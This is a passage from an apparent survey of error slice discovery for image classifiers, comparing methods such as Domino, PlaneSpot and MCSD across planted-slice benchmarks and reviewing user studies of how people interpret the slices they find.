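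- A noisy-label slice is a subclass in which 1% to 30% of the labels are wrong.

The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. An invented example starts with 1,000 photographs of faces, half of them smiling and half wearing glasses. If the two attributes were unrelated, about 250 faces would have both. For a correlation of 0.6, the researchers would select 400 faces with both, 400 with neither, 100 with only a smile, and 100 with only glasses. A smile detector trained on these photographs could be right 80% of the time just by detecting glasses. It would then fail on the 200 faces with only one of the attributes, which are the planted slice.

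Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and kept the setting if the network's accuracy was at least ten points lower on the slice. This gave them 1,235 settings, of which 706 had correlation slices, 327 had noisy-label slices and 202 had rare slices. A trained network may also fail on coherent groups that nobody labeled, and a method that returns one of those gets no credit, so the researchers also simulated models by drawing predictions at random. For photographs, a simulated model was correct on about 40% of images inside the slice and 75% of those outside it. The errors outside the slice followed no pattern, so there was probably no other coherent group of errors to find.

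The main score was precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked members that belong to the true slice. Each true slice received the score of the discovered slice that matched it best. Domino identified 36% of the slices in the 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, its average precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method.

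On correlation slices, a much simpler procedure did better. It sorts the inputs into the cells of the confusion matrix without using an embedding, so all the misses form one group and all the false alarms another. For example, if the smile detector relies on glasses, nearly everyone it misses is smiling without glasses, so the missed smiles are already half of the planted slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues concluded that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when a correlation is strong. That is a significant concession, because 57% of their settings contain correlation slices. However, the confusion matrix doesn't show what the misses have in common, so someone would still have to notice that the people in them aren't wearing glasses.

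The benchmark also compared Domino's results with different embeddings. With simulated models that classified photographs, its average precision-at-10 was 0.570 using CLIP embeddings and about nine points lower using those of BiT, a network trained only on images. With trained models, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both were nearly 15 points ahead of the classifier's own activations. For these more realistic models, using embeddings from a large outside network helped, but it made no difference whether that network had also learned from text.

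Naming the slices still requires text. Domino ranked thousands of candidate phrases and put the correct name or a synonym first in 41.0% of the settings with correlation slices, 39.0% of those with noisy labels and 34.7% of those with rare slices. The correct name was among the top ten in 55.4%, 48.7% and 57.4% of these settings, respectively. These are good results for a search over so many phrases, but a user who trusted the top phrase would be wrong more often than not.

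A result can also score well on precision-at-10 and still mislead users. Plumb and colleagues looked at some of the examples that Eyuboglu and colleagues had published, in which the planted slices were people wearing glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people. Domino returned images of men wearing glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. These all belonged to the planted slices, so they counted as correct, but a user could easily conclude that the model had a problem with gender.

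### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

Plumb and colleagues wanted test cases in which they knew every error slice, so they generated the images themselves. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, consists of simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The pictures in each dataset vary in six to eight features, such as color, size, texture and background. A network learns to detect whether a picture contains a square.

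The researchers planted one to three slices in each network. Five to seven features defined each slice, for instance an orange striped square on a speckled background with some text. Every training picture in a slice had the wrong label, while all the test labels were correct. The networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them, so very few errors could come from a slice that nobody planted.

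Complete knowledge of the slices makes it possible to calculate two rates. Let $T_1, \ldots, T_M$ be the true error slices and $R_1, \ldots, R_K$ the slices that a method returns. A returned slice belongs to a true one if a large enough share of its members come from it:

$$\frac{|R_k \cap T_m|}{|R_k|} \ge \lambda_p .$$

Let $U_m$ be all the images in the returned slices that belong to $T_m$, taken together. The method has found $T_m$ if these images cover enough of it:

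$$\frac{|U_m \cap T_m|}{|T_m|} \ge \lambda_r .$$

Plumb and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.8 for SpotCheck. The discovery rate is the share of true slices that the method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that belong to no true slice:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{|U_m \cap T_m|}{|T_m|} \ge \lambda_r\right], \qquad \text{FDR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_m \frac{|R_k \cap T_m|}{|R_k|} < \lambda_p\right].$$

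The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model fails on all zebras, and the test data contain 100 of them. A method returns three groups that don't overlap. The first has 50 images, including 45 zebras with people. The second has 20 images, including 10 zebras. The third has 50 images, including 44 zebras without people. The first and third groups belong to the zebra slice and together cover 89% of it, so the discovery rate is 1. The second group is a false discovery because only half its images are zebras, so the false discovery rate is one third. If the method had returned only the first group, it would have covered 45% of the zebras and the discovery rate would have been 0, even though the group's precision-at-10 could have been perfect.

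Combining groups in this way assumes that a person who sees both kinds of zebra will realize that the model fails on zebras in general. The false discovery rate is also slightly favorable to the methods, because Plumb and colleagues calculated it only over the highest-ranked slices needed to reach the discovery rate and left out any model for which a method found nothing.

### Results on drawings and photographs

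Plumb and colleagues used 100 SpotCheck models to compare PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino and Barlow, a 2021 method that divides up an embedding with a decision tree. They then repeated the comparison on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labeled the objects. There the networks had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted slices were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". A smaller test on another collection, OpenImages, used kinds of birds as the slices.

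| Method | SpotCheck: discovery rate | SpotCheck: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Finding slices is clearly much harder in photographs than in drawings, since success rates fell even though the photograph tests used looser thresholds. Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5 for COCO, and they lowered the coverage threshold further, to 0.3, for OpenImages. The best method still missed about half of the planted slices in COCO. The researchers warn against using the SpotCheck rates to estimate how well a method will do on realistic data. Some of the drop may come from settings such as Domino's gamma, which they had tuned on drawings with known slices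 and could not tune again for each set of photographs.

The table has no false discovery rate for photographs, because a network trained on real images probably has natural error slices besides the planted ones. If a method returns a group that matches no planted slice, nobody can tell from the benchmark whether the group is a false alarm or a real discovery. The false discovery rates of 2% to 9% therefore apply only to drawings of shapes.

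In 25 of the 90 models trained on COCO photographs, at least one planted failure did not take hold, meaning that the model's recall was less than 20 points lower on the slice than elsewhere. Plumb and colleagues excluded those models. Failures planted in narrow slices such as "elephants with people" took hold less often than those in broad slices, particularly when the researchers tried to plant several at once, so the remaining 65 models overrepresent broad slices, which are also easier to find.

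### Several slices, narrow slices and settings

Planted slices let researchers change one factor at a time. On SpotCheck, every method found a smaller share of the slices as the number planted per model rose from one to three, and the false discovery rate rose too. The share found also fell with more slices on COCO, in a separate set of models where all the slices were broad. Plumb and colleagues note that earlier evaluations, including Domino's, mostly planted one slice per model and so probably overestimated how well the methods perform.

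Narrow slices were harder to find for all four methods on COCO, and for all but Spotlight on SpotCheck's drawings. In SpotCheck, each feature takes one of two values at random, so adding a feature to a slice's definition roughly halves the number of pictures that fit it. All four methods also had more trouble when the definition included whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Domino and Barlow, which use outside embeddings, were more sensitive to the choice of features than PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use embeddings from the network being tested.

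A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In the tuning runs, Spotlight found 88% of the slices when its minimum size was set to either 1% or 2% of the data, but only 49% at 0.5% and 48% at 4%. The 1% and 2% settings tied on average but differed considerably in how well they found slices of different narrowness. There may be no single setting that is best for all of the slices in one model.

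The other methods also merged distinct slices. Of the images in the slices each method missed, 39% were in merged groups for Barlow, 36% for Domino and 33% for Spotlight. Their other failures differed from PlaneSpot's. Spotlight correctly picked out 46% of the images in the slices it missed, too few to reach the threshold, and left 13% out of its groups. The images that PlaneSpot did not merge were mostly in groups with too many images from outside any error slice.

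These counts treat every slice as a separate problem, but a model's faults may be related. *HiBug2* reports an experiment where fixing one slice also improved the model on slices that shared some of its tags, which suggests a common cause. Plumb and colleagues cite studies where repairing one failure made others worse. If a method finds only two of three slices, repairing those two could therefore make the model worse on the third.

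### Manifold compactness

Benchmarks with planted slices measure coherence by whether a returned group matches an existing label. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, object that this misses any pattern the labels don't cover. They propose measuring coherence directly, by how closely the members of a slice are connected in an embedding.

Their measure links each input to its ten nearest neighbors. Write $q_{ij} = 1$ if input $j$ is among the ten nearest neighbors of input $i$, and $q_{ij} = 0$ if it is not. The manifold compactness of a slice $S$ is

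$$\text{MC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} q_{ij},$$

which is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbors that are also in the slice. The word "manifold" refers to the idea that data with many coordinates usually lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Chains of near neighbors follow that surface, whereas a straight-line distance can cut across it.

The whole dataset always has a compactness of 10, the maximum, because it contains every image's neighbors. The measure can therefore only compare slices of equal size, so Yu and colleagues hold the size fixed. They checked it on groups that should become more coherent as they get narrower. Narrowing from all people with blond hair to only blond men increased the ordinary variance of the embeddings from 36.2 to 39.6, which would suggest that the narrower group is less coherent. Compactness, however, rose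 at every such step in the data they tried.

Their search method, MCSD, gives each input a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximizes the sum of error and compactness:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n .$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on input $i$, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $\alpha$ limits the size of the slice to 5% of a small dataset or 1% of a larger one. The inputs with the highest weights become the slice. To find another slice, the user removes the first one and runs the search again.

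The coefficient $\lambda$ plays much the same role as Domino's gamma, but in the opposite direction, since a higher $\lambda$ gives links between images more weight relative to the model's errors. With full weights, adding an image to the slice increases the objective by the image's loss plus $\lambda$ for every link between it and the current members. Suppose $\lambda = 1$. If the model gave an image's correct label a probability of 5%, the image has a loss of about 3, so it adds about 3 if it has no links. An image that the model classified correctly with 90% confidence has a loss of about 0.1, but if it has links to and from five members, those ten links raise its contribution to about 10.1. The search can therefore fill a slice with images that the model classified correctly.

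Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off with a classifier that was 76.4% accurate on people with blond hair. At $\lambda = 0.8$, its accuracy on the slice was 18.1% and the slice's compactness was 3.71. At $\lambda = 2$, accuracy was 33.8% and compactness was 8.09. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 increased accuracy to 45.1% without making the slice more compact.

They then tested MCSD on the 886 settings of dcbench that are public, all of them photographs. Before doing so they found that, in a number of cases, the model did better on a labeled "error slice" than it did overall. They therefore scored only the slice with the worst performance in each setting. The average precision-at-10 was as follows:

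| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

MCSD scores highest on all three slice types. Since precision-at-10 does not measure compactness, this is evidence that searching for compact groups helps. But the comparison omits the simplest alternative, the confusion-matrix split, which beat Domino on correlation slices in the original benchmark. MCSD may not beat it on those slices.

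MCSD also had the highest compactness scores, but that is less informative because it maximizes compactness directly. The other methods are a better test of the measure. On rare and noisy-label slices, ranking them by compactness gave the same order as ranking them by precision. On correlation slices, Spotlight scored higher than Domino on compactness, although Domino was more precise. A correlation slice such as "smiling without glasses" can include many different kinds of faces, so a group can be correct without being compact.

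### Why the ranking reverses

PlaneSpot was the best of the four methods that Plumb and colleagues tested and the worst of the four that Yu and colleagues tested. It led Domino by 24 points on SpotCheck and trailed it by 34 on the rare slices of dcbench. The benchmarks' different scores probably aren't the main reason for the reversal. On SpotCheck, a method gets credit only if at least 80% of a returned group comes from the true slice. PlaneSpot's precision-at-10 on dcbench was 18%, which would be unlikely if it usually met that standard there.

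A more likely reason is how concentrated the errors are in the planted slice. If 500 of 10,000 test images belong to the slice, a SpotCheck network gets nearly all of those 500 wrong and about 1% of the others, or 95 images, so about 84% of its errors are in the slice. A dcbench network might get 20% of the slice wrong and 10% of everything else, which is 100 errors inside the slice and 950 outside, so fewer than one in ten of its errors are in the slice. PlaneSpot adds the model's confidence to its two-dimensional map, and low confidence practically identifies the slice on SpotCheck but mostly picks out unrelated mistakes on dcbench.

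The embedding probably matters as well. A SpotCheck network learns wrong labels for one specific group of pictures, so it has to learn to recognize that group, and its embedding should therefore set the group apart. When Domino used this embedding instead of CLIP's on these drawings, it improved enough to remove most of PlaneSpot's lead. A network trained on very few examples of a rare subclass does not have to learn to recognize it. Yu and colleagues ran the methods with CLIP embeddings, so PlaneSpot had to compress a description of everything in a photograph into two dimensions. However, they varied the embedding only for MCSD, so their results do not show how much this hurt PlaneSpot's performance.

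The tests also differ in the number of slices, and the COCO results give direct evidence on this difference. Yu and colleagues scored one slice per setting. On COCO, Domino found more of the slices than PlaneSpot when each model had a single broad one, and PlaneSpot did better only when there were several. Domino therefore ranked above PlaneSpot in the COCO condition most like dcbench, as it did on dcbench, even though Plumb and colleagues had designed the COCO test and used the tested network's own embedding for PlaneSpot.

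Other methods' scores vary just as much between tests. *CB-SLICE* tested several methods on Waterbirds, a dataset where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. With an ordinary network, Spotlight's precision-at-10 was 0.05, although it had found 79% of the slices on SpotCheck. *CB-SLICE* suggests the reason is that a high loss does not distinguish one kind of failure from another. Domino scored 0.53 in the same test, whereas *GH-ESD* lists it at 1.00 on Waterbirds.

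A difference in the data may account for much of that gap. In the official validation set, the backgrounds are not tied to the type of bird, so the two error slices are well represented. Because that set reveals information about the slices, *CB-SLICE* drew its validation images from the training data, where waterbirds on land are rare. A user with an ordinary dataset would face this harder situation.

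In all of these comparisons, the researchers' new method ranked at or near the top. This need not mean the tests were unfair, since people naturally test a method under the conditions they designed it for. But a rank on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a method will do on another kind of failure. It would be more useful to know how many slices a model has, how narrow they are and how strongly they concentrate its errors, but nobody knows these things about a real model.

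### How planted slices differ from natural ones

Planting slices is still the most direct way to measure recall and false alarms, and it allows controlled experiments that natural errors do not. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether natural slices behave like planted ones.

SpotCheck tests methods on an unusually extreme kind of failure, one that should be easier to find than most. It mislabels every training picture in a slice, which produced the intended failures in all its models. When the researchers instead flipped each label with a probability of 50%, the failures appeared in only 36 of 50 models, and at 30%, they appeared in only 5 of 50. Leaving the pictures out of the training data produced the failures in none of the 50. Few real datasets mislabel every member of a group, and real models do fail on groups that are rare in their training data. Faults that researchers plant in language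 models may also be easier to find than most real ones.

The slices in dcbench are milder and closer to known cases, but the proportions of each type are partly arbitrary. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed 13 reports of error slices in real systems. They classified seven as correlation slices, such as a melanoma detector that relied on the ink marks dermatologists draw on suspicious moles. Five were rare slices, including African American speakers in speech recognition, and only one came from noisy labels. In the benchmark, 26% of the settings have noisy labels and 16% have rare slices. The 13 published cases are also not a random sample, because they include only failures that people noticed without a slice discovery method.

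Even a correct label may not describe the failure well. On Waterbirds, researchers usually treat all landbirds in front of water as a true error slice, but the model in *CB-SLICE* classified about 80% of them correctly. One group it misclassified was landbirds that it predicted to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labeled medium-sized in the data were waterbirds, so size was also a misleading cue, particularly with a lake in the background. A method that returned only this group would have a perfect precision-at-10 and be more informative than the label, but it would cover too little of the labeled slice to count as having found it.

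*GH-ESD* instead starts from errors that models really made. Three researchers examined the mistakes of four object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 images. They defined 42 error slices, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2.

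A language model also judged whether each method's proposed slices were related to any of the experts' slices. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, of which 74% were related, and matched 90% of the experts' slices. HiBug2 proposed 3,666, of which 36% were related, and matched 71% of the experts' slices. The criterion was loose, and *GH-ESD* notes that recall depends heavily on how one matches slices that can split or merge.

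These errors are natural, but the slices are limited to those that three experts could recognize and describe. The researchers also replaced every model prediction outside those slices with the correct answer, so that a method could not lose points for finding something the experts had missed. This removed the scattered mistakes that make slices hard to find in practice, along with any coherent failures the experts had overlooked.

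## What people conclude from discovered slices

Tests with planted slices compare the images a method returns with a list of right answers. In ordinary use, a person looks at the images, decides what they have in common and acts on that conclusion. Suppose a company is testing a stop-sign detector for cars, and one slice seems to show signs in snow. The company might collect more photographs in snowy regions or delay its launch there. If the detector works as well in snow as elsewhere, that effort is wasted, and retraining on snow could make the detector worse on other signs.

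Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* to explain why someone should check the conclusions people draw from slices. To their knowledge, they were the first to test whether those conclusions are correct. The inventors of earlier methods had mostly written the slice descriptions themselves, and they took being able to describe a slice as a sign that the method worked.

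### An experiment with 180 hypotheses

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to recognize objects in COCO photographs and planted no errors. They chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of images in which the network had missed the object. The random samples represented what someone would see by simply scrolling through the errors. This made 60 sets of images.

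Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning each examined 12 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. They first saw 40 random photographs of the object and the network's accuracy on it, then the top 20 images of a set, with the errors outlined in red. They described a group on which they thought the network did worse, selected the images that fit the description and rated how hard the description was to write. Three people examined each set, and the study produced 180 written hypotheses in total.

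Let $D$ be all the images of an object and $G$ all those that fit a participant's description. The performance gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}(D) - \text{accuracy}(G) ,$$

and the researchers called a hypothesis correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. Finding every member of $G$ for 180 descriptions would have taken too long, so they estimated both accuracies from samples. CLIP ranked the images of the object by similarity to the description. The researchers looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit, without seeing which ones the network had missed. For "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", for instance, they required at least one person in the picture and food in a person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They compared the network's accuracy on this sample with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain caption such as "a photo of a giraffe". For 44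 hypotheses they found fewer than 15 fitting images, so they dropped those and kept 136.

Of the hypotheses they could check, 73% were correct for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The same four researchers had introduced PlaneSpot, so bias toward their own method does not explain Domino's higher score.

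Randomly chosen errors were a better guide than one might expect, probably because a group with twice the average error rate is twice as common among the errors as among all images. Participants could have noticed this by comparing the errors with the 40 ordinary photographs they had.

### Coherent slices were no more reliable

Participants judged the two methods' slices to be more coherent than sets of random errors. On average, they found that 12.9 of the 20 images in a Domino slice fit the description, and 12.8 in a PlaneSpot slice, compared with 8.8 for random errors. They also found the methods' slices easier to describe.

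But hypotheses about more coherent slices were no more likely to be correct. For slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the rank correlation between the number of fitting images and the size of the performance gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of the hypotheses about slices where at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about the two methods' slices.

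The zebra example from Plumb and colleagues shows how this can happen. If a model is right on 90% of all zebras and 90% of "zebras with people", a method may return only the 10% of "zebras with people" that the model misses. These images can fill the whole page that a participant sees, and they all fit the description. A participant who mistakes the model's 0% accuracy on them for its accuracy on $G$ will conclude that the gap is 90 points, when it is actually zero.

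Searching for high error causes this selection effect. Searching for coherence as well, as Yu and colleagues do, does not prevent it. If a method replaces an image of a zebra that the model classified correctly with one that it missed, the slice's error rate goes up but its coherence stays the same, because both images show a zebra with people.

The effect is limited because most methods select regions of an embedding rather than individual images. If the missed zebras lie among the others, a region that contains them will also contain correctly classified ones. But Domino also groups images by the model's prediction, and PlaneSpot by its confidence, which helps them separate the misses from their neighbors. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so it leaves out the correctly classified images. In its Waterbirds test, someone who saw only the misclassified landbirds in front of water could easily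 think that the model fails on nearly all landbirds in front of water, when it classifies most of them correctly.

Tests with planted slices mostly can't reveal this problem. If a model does fail on zebras, a slice of only missed zebras still leads to the right description. A slice misleads when it is drawn from a group that is not an error slice, and a method can only assemble one if the model makes enough mistakes in that group. The networks in SpotCheck made very few such mistakes.

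### Three readers, one slice

Johnson and colleagues also found that people often describe the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. Everyone described one PlaneSpot slice as "broccoli on pizza", but participants gave three different descriptions of another.

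In a pilot study, participants could write whatever they liked, and many combined two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The final instructions removed this source of disagreement by asking for a single concept that fit as many images as possible.

The amount of disagreement depends on what counts as the same description. Two annotators compared the descriptions in pairs, and the researchers treated a pair as equivalent if either annotator did. By this standard, 48 of the 120 pairs were equivalent, but both annotators judged only 26 to be so. However, the comparison could also overstate disagreement, because "a photo of a child eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" would count as different, although they describe overlapping groups and could both be correct.

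One person's interpretation of a slice is therefore only one hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use the disagreement by discussing several hypotheses about each slice. Testing on more images could then help the team choose between them.

### How far to trust these numbers

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers checked the hypotheses. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views of an object first. The network recognized 88% of the broccoli in the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all the broccoli. The researchers used those 100 images for comparison because the sample for each hypothesis probably had the same bias.

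They also tried two other checks. Both compared each sample with all images of the object, but the second chose its samples by ranking images on how much better they matched the hypothesis than the plain caption.

| Share of hypotheses that were correct | Main check | Compared with all images | Different ranking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
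| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, and the correlation between coherence and correctness stays between 0.06 and 0.08. But the study cannot establish whether people are correct roughly one third or two thirds of the time.

The check may also have counted some wrong hypotheses as correct. The researchers drew their samples from the same images that the methods had searched, so a sample could include errors that the participant had already seen. For example, if 10 of the 40 broccoli photographs in a sample were such errors, and the network had 88% accuracy on the other 30, the same as on the comparison images, its accuracy on the whole sample would be 66%. The hypothesis would count as correct even though the network did no worse on broccoli photographs in general. It is unclear how often this happened.

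The 44 dropped hypotheses also add uncertainty. Nine came from random errors and 35 from the two methods, which suggests that the methods led people to describe rarer groups. Those groups could include real error slices that are too small to check in this way.

The finding about coherence comes from only about 85 hypotheses, so the measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. Measured coherence also depends on how broad the description is. "Giraffes outdoors" would fit almost every image in a slice, but it would also fit almost every giraffe in the dataset, so its performance gap would be near zero. Vague descriptions like this could hide a real advantage of coherent slices. The study therefore shows that coherence is not good evidence of an error slice, but it doesn't rule out a relationship between the two.

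Finally, the participants were all students, and they examined one network's mistakes on everyday photographs. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more with each other and notice features that a student would miss. But their expertise would not remove the selection effect, because they still would not see the correctly classified images.

### Confidence without good grounds

Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, observed a similar mistake in a study of bias in CLIP. They took the 3,000 images that best matched "a photo of a person" and calculated how far each rose or fell in the ranking when the caption changed to "a photo of a CEO". Participants had to collect groups of similar images that moved in the same direction. A second task used houses and "nice" houses.

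Each of the 22 participants used either a plain list of images, sorted by how far each had moved, or VLSlice, an interactive tool that groups similar images into clusters. For any group a user has started, VLSlice can suggest similar clusters and "counterfactual" ones, which look similar but moved the other way.

People using VLSlice collected about 85 more images per task, and their groups were more coherent. To measure coherence, the researchers inserted up to two outliers into a set of eight images from a group and asked annotators to identify them. The annotators' F1 score was 0.215 higher for VLSlice groups. The number of groups people found and the number of fitting images they overlooked did not differ significantly.

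Users of the sorted list rated their confidence at 5.45 out of 7, nearly as high as the 5.73 reported by VLSlice users. Many list users created a group called "formal wear" that contained only masculine-looking people in suits. One VLSlice user began with a similar group but, after looking at the counterfactual clusters and other suggestions, realized it was "men in suits" and searched for women's formal clothes separately. The same pattern appeared with glasses, where masculine-looking people wearing them moved up in the CEO ranking and a cluster of feminine-looking people wearing them moved down.

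Sorting images by outcome creates much the same problem as searching for errors, because the top of the list contains only the group members that support the conclusion. Counterexamples seem to help, but only a handful of observations support this. The two interfaces differed in several ways, and Slyman and colleagues did not test the counterfactual clusters separately.

Johnson and colleagues also propose showing people examples that contradict their hypothesis. A newer system, *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), does something similar for a language model that writes the descriptions. It groups questions that the tested model answered wrongly, then pairs failures at the edge of each group with the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The model writing the descriptions can use these pairs to identify where the failure stops.

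### User studies since 2025

Several newer studies have asked people what they think of a tool, which is easier than checking whether their conclusions are right. In *HiBug2*, four practitioners compared the method with its predecessor on coherence, coverage, insight and user experience. *CLEAR* (2025), which presents a tool for analyzing language model errors, includes a questionnaire on whether users trust the tool's output and feel confident that they understand the model. The sorted-list users in the VLSlice study also felt confident, so such ratings are weak evidence that users' conclusions are accurate.

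In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) watched six driver-assistance experts use a tool for examining object detectors. The tool clusters false alarms and misses, then has language models explain what went wrong in each cluster. To estimate how often the detector fails, it adds correct detections that lie close to the errors in the embedding. This should reduce the selection effect, but one expert's test shows that some of the effect may remain.

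The expert suspected that snow made cars harder to detect and searched for "car in the snow weather". The resulting slice had five false alarms and eight misses. The tool reported a precision of 0.38 (38% of the detections were real cars) and a recall of 0.27 (the detector found 27% of the cars), compared with about 0.8 for both over all the data. But with these figures, the tool can have counted only three correct detections. It writes explanations only for errors, so the text search covers only errors, and a snowy car that the detector found counts only if it happens to lie near one. Snow may well be a problem, but this test does not establish that, and nobody checked the conclusion on new photographs.

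The written explanations could also mislead. For one group of errors, the tool's explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that the towels and pillows had hidden part of the dog. Two of the six experts found the explanations superficial. Experts also found causes that the tool had missed. In one airport scene, the detector had correctly identified a car that the human labeler had overlooked.

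The selection effect is easier to avoid in tabular data, because a rule such as "married and no capital gains" picks out every matching row, including those the model got right. *Divisi* (2025) presents a tool that searches for such rules and calculates their error rates on data not used in the search. In a study, 13 data scientists still disagreed about which groups were worth reporting. Some wanted high error rates, while others wanted groups that covered most of the errors or were simple enough to explain to a client. Five wondered whether a pattern might be due to chance or a misleading correlation, and the tool could not determine this.

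*Divisi* also applies the tool to about 38,000 prompts, each with two language model responses that people or models had labeled safe or unsafe. When a prompt contained words related to both law enforcement and laws, both responses were unsafe 84% of the time. The figure was 80% for all prompts with words related to law enforcement and 52% for all prompts with words related to laws. Someone who read only the unsafe examples might have concluded that the two topics mattered equally.

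### The case for coherence

Coherence is still a reasonable goal. People usually need a description of a slice before they can act on it, and only a coherent slice can be described. A description also makes a conclusion testable. Johnson and colleagues could look for further images only because participants had said what to look for.

*CB-SLICE* argues for small, uniform slices over broad ones for a similar reason. A model's mistakes on blond men might include separate problems with young men and with men with rosy cheeks, which a single large slice would hide. But narrow slices contain fewer images to test, and each extra slice is another chance for a misleading selection.

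Some repairs need images similar to a slice but no written description of it. Yan and colleagues retrained a person detector on images resembling eight slices that experts had saved. The detector's overall score rose from 0.754 to 0.785 when they chose the images by similarity to the slices' written descriptions, and to 0.788 when they used similarity to the slices' images alone. Another round of training on the original data lowered the score to 0.727. The researchers measured these scores on the same images in which they had found the slices, so the gains on new images could be smaller.

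## Testing slice descriptions on new images

In a new-input test, researchers collect new inputs that fit a slice's description, run the model on them and count the failures. If a stop-sign detector has trouble with snow, for example, it should miss many signs in snowy photographs that were not used to find the slice. The new inputs are needed because scores on the images that suggested the slice cannot show whether its description holds more widely.

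This avoids the selection effect because the images are chosen for what they show, not for how the model classified them. The test needs enough images to estimate the failure rate precisely. Fourteen failures in 50 images give a failure rate of 28%, but the true rate could plausibly range from about 17% to 42%.

The original dataset often can't supply that many, so Johnson and colleagues had to drop 44 of their 180 hypotheses. *FailureAtlas* argues that slice discovery in general has this problem, because a method that searches a fixed dataset can't find failures on kinds of images the dataset lacks. New images can come from the web or an image generator, and for text, a language model can write the new inputs.

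### AdaVision

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that relies on new images to find model failures. It starts with a description, called a topic, and looks for topics on which the model fails far more often than usual.

A user of AdaVision types a topic, such as "stop sign". The tool embeds the phrase with CLIP and retrieves the closest images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. The tested model processes these images, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.

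The next round uses those marks. AdaVision draws up to three of the marked images, favoring those that the model got wrong with high confidence, and blends their embeddings into one, $q_i$. It then combines this with the embedding of the topic's text, $q_t$:

$$q = \frac{1}{\sin\alpha}\Big[\, q_t \sin(\lambda\alpha) + q_i \sin(\alpha - \lambda\alpha) \Big] .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two embeddings and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query is the text embedding alone at $\lambda = 1$, the image embedding alone at $\lambda = 0$, and a point on the arc between them for other values. The new query retrieves images that still fit the topic but look more like the earlier failures. A small classifier, retrained in under a second after each round, moves likely failures to the top of the list, and a second classifier moves likely off-topic images to the bottom.

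When a person runs out of ideas, AdaVision uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to suggest more topics. It prompts GPT-3 with requests such as "List some unusual varieties of [object]" and then gives it the topics that have produced the most failures so far. The person decides which suggestions to pursue.

Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried AdaVision on ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, Google's commercial object detector, and an image captioning model. Each person did one round with AdaVision and one with a plain CLIP search that didn't adapt or suggest topics. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Using it, 28 of the 40 found at least one topic with ten failures (eight for the object detector), compared with 16 using the plain search. They found, for example, that ViT-H/14 tended to label any picture of a kitchen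 countertop as a microwave, and that the detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

These counts do not show that the topics have high failure rates. AdaVision steers toward failures, and with five billion images to draw on, it could probably find ten even in a topic where the model is usually right. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on images the participants had not seen.

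### AdaVision against Domino

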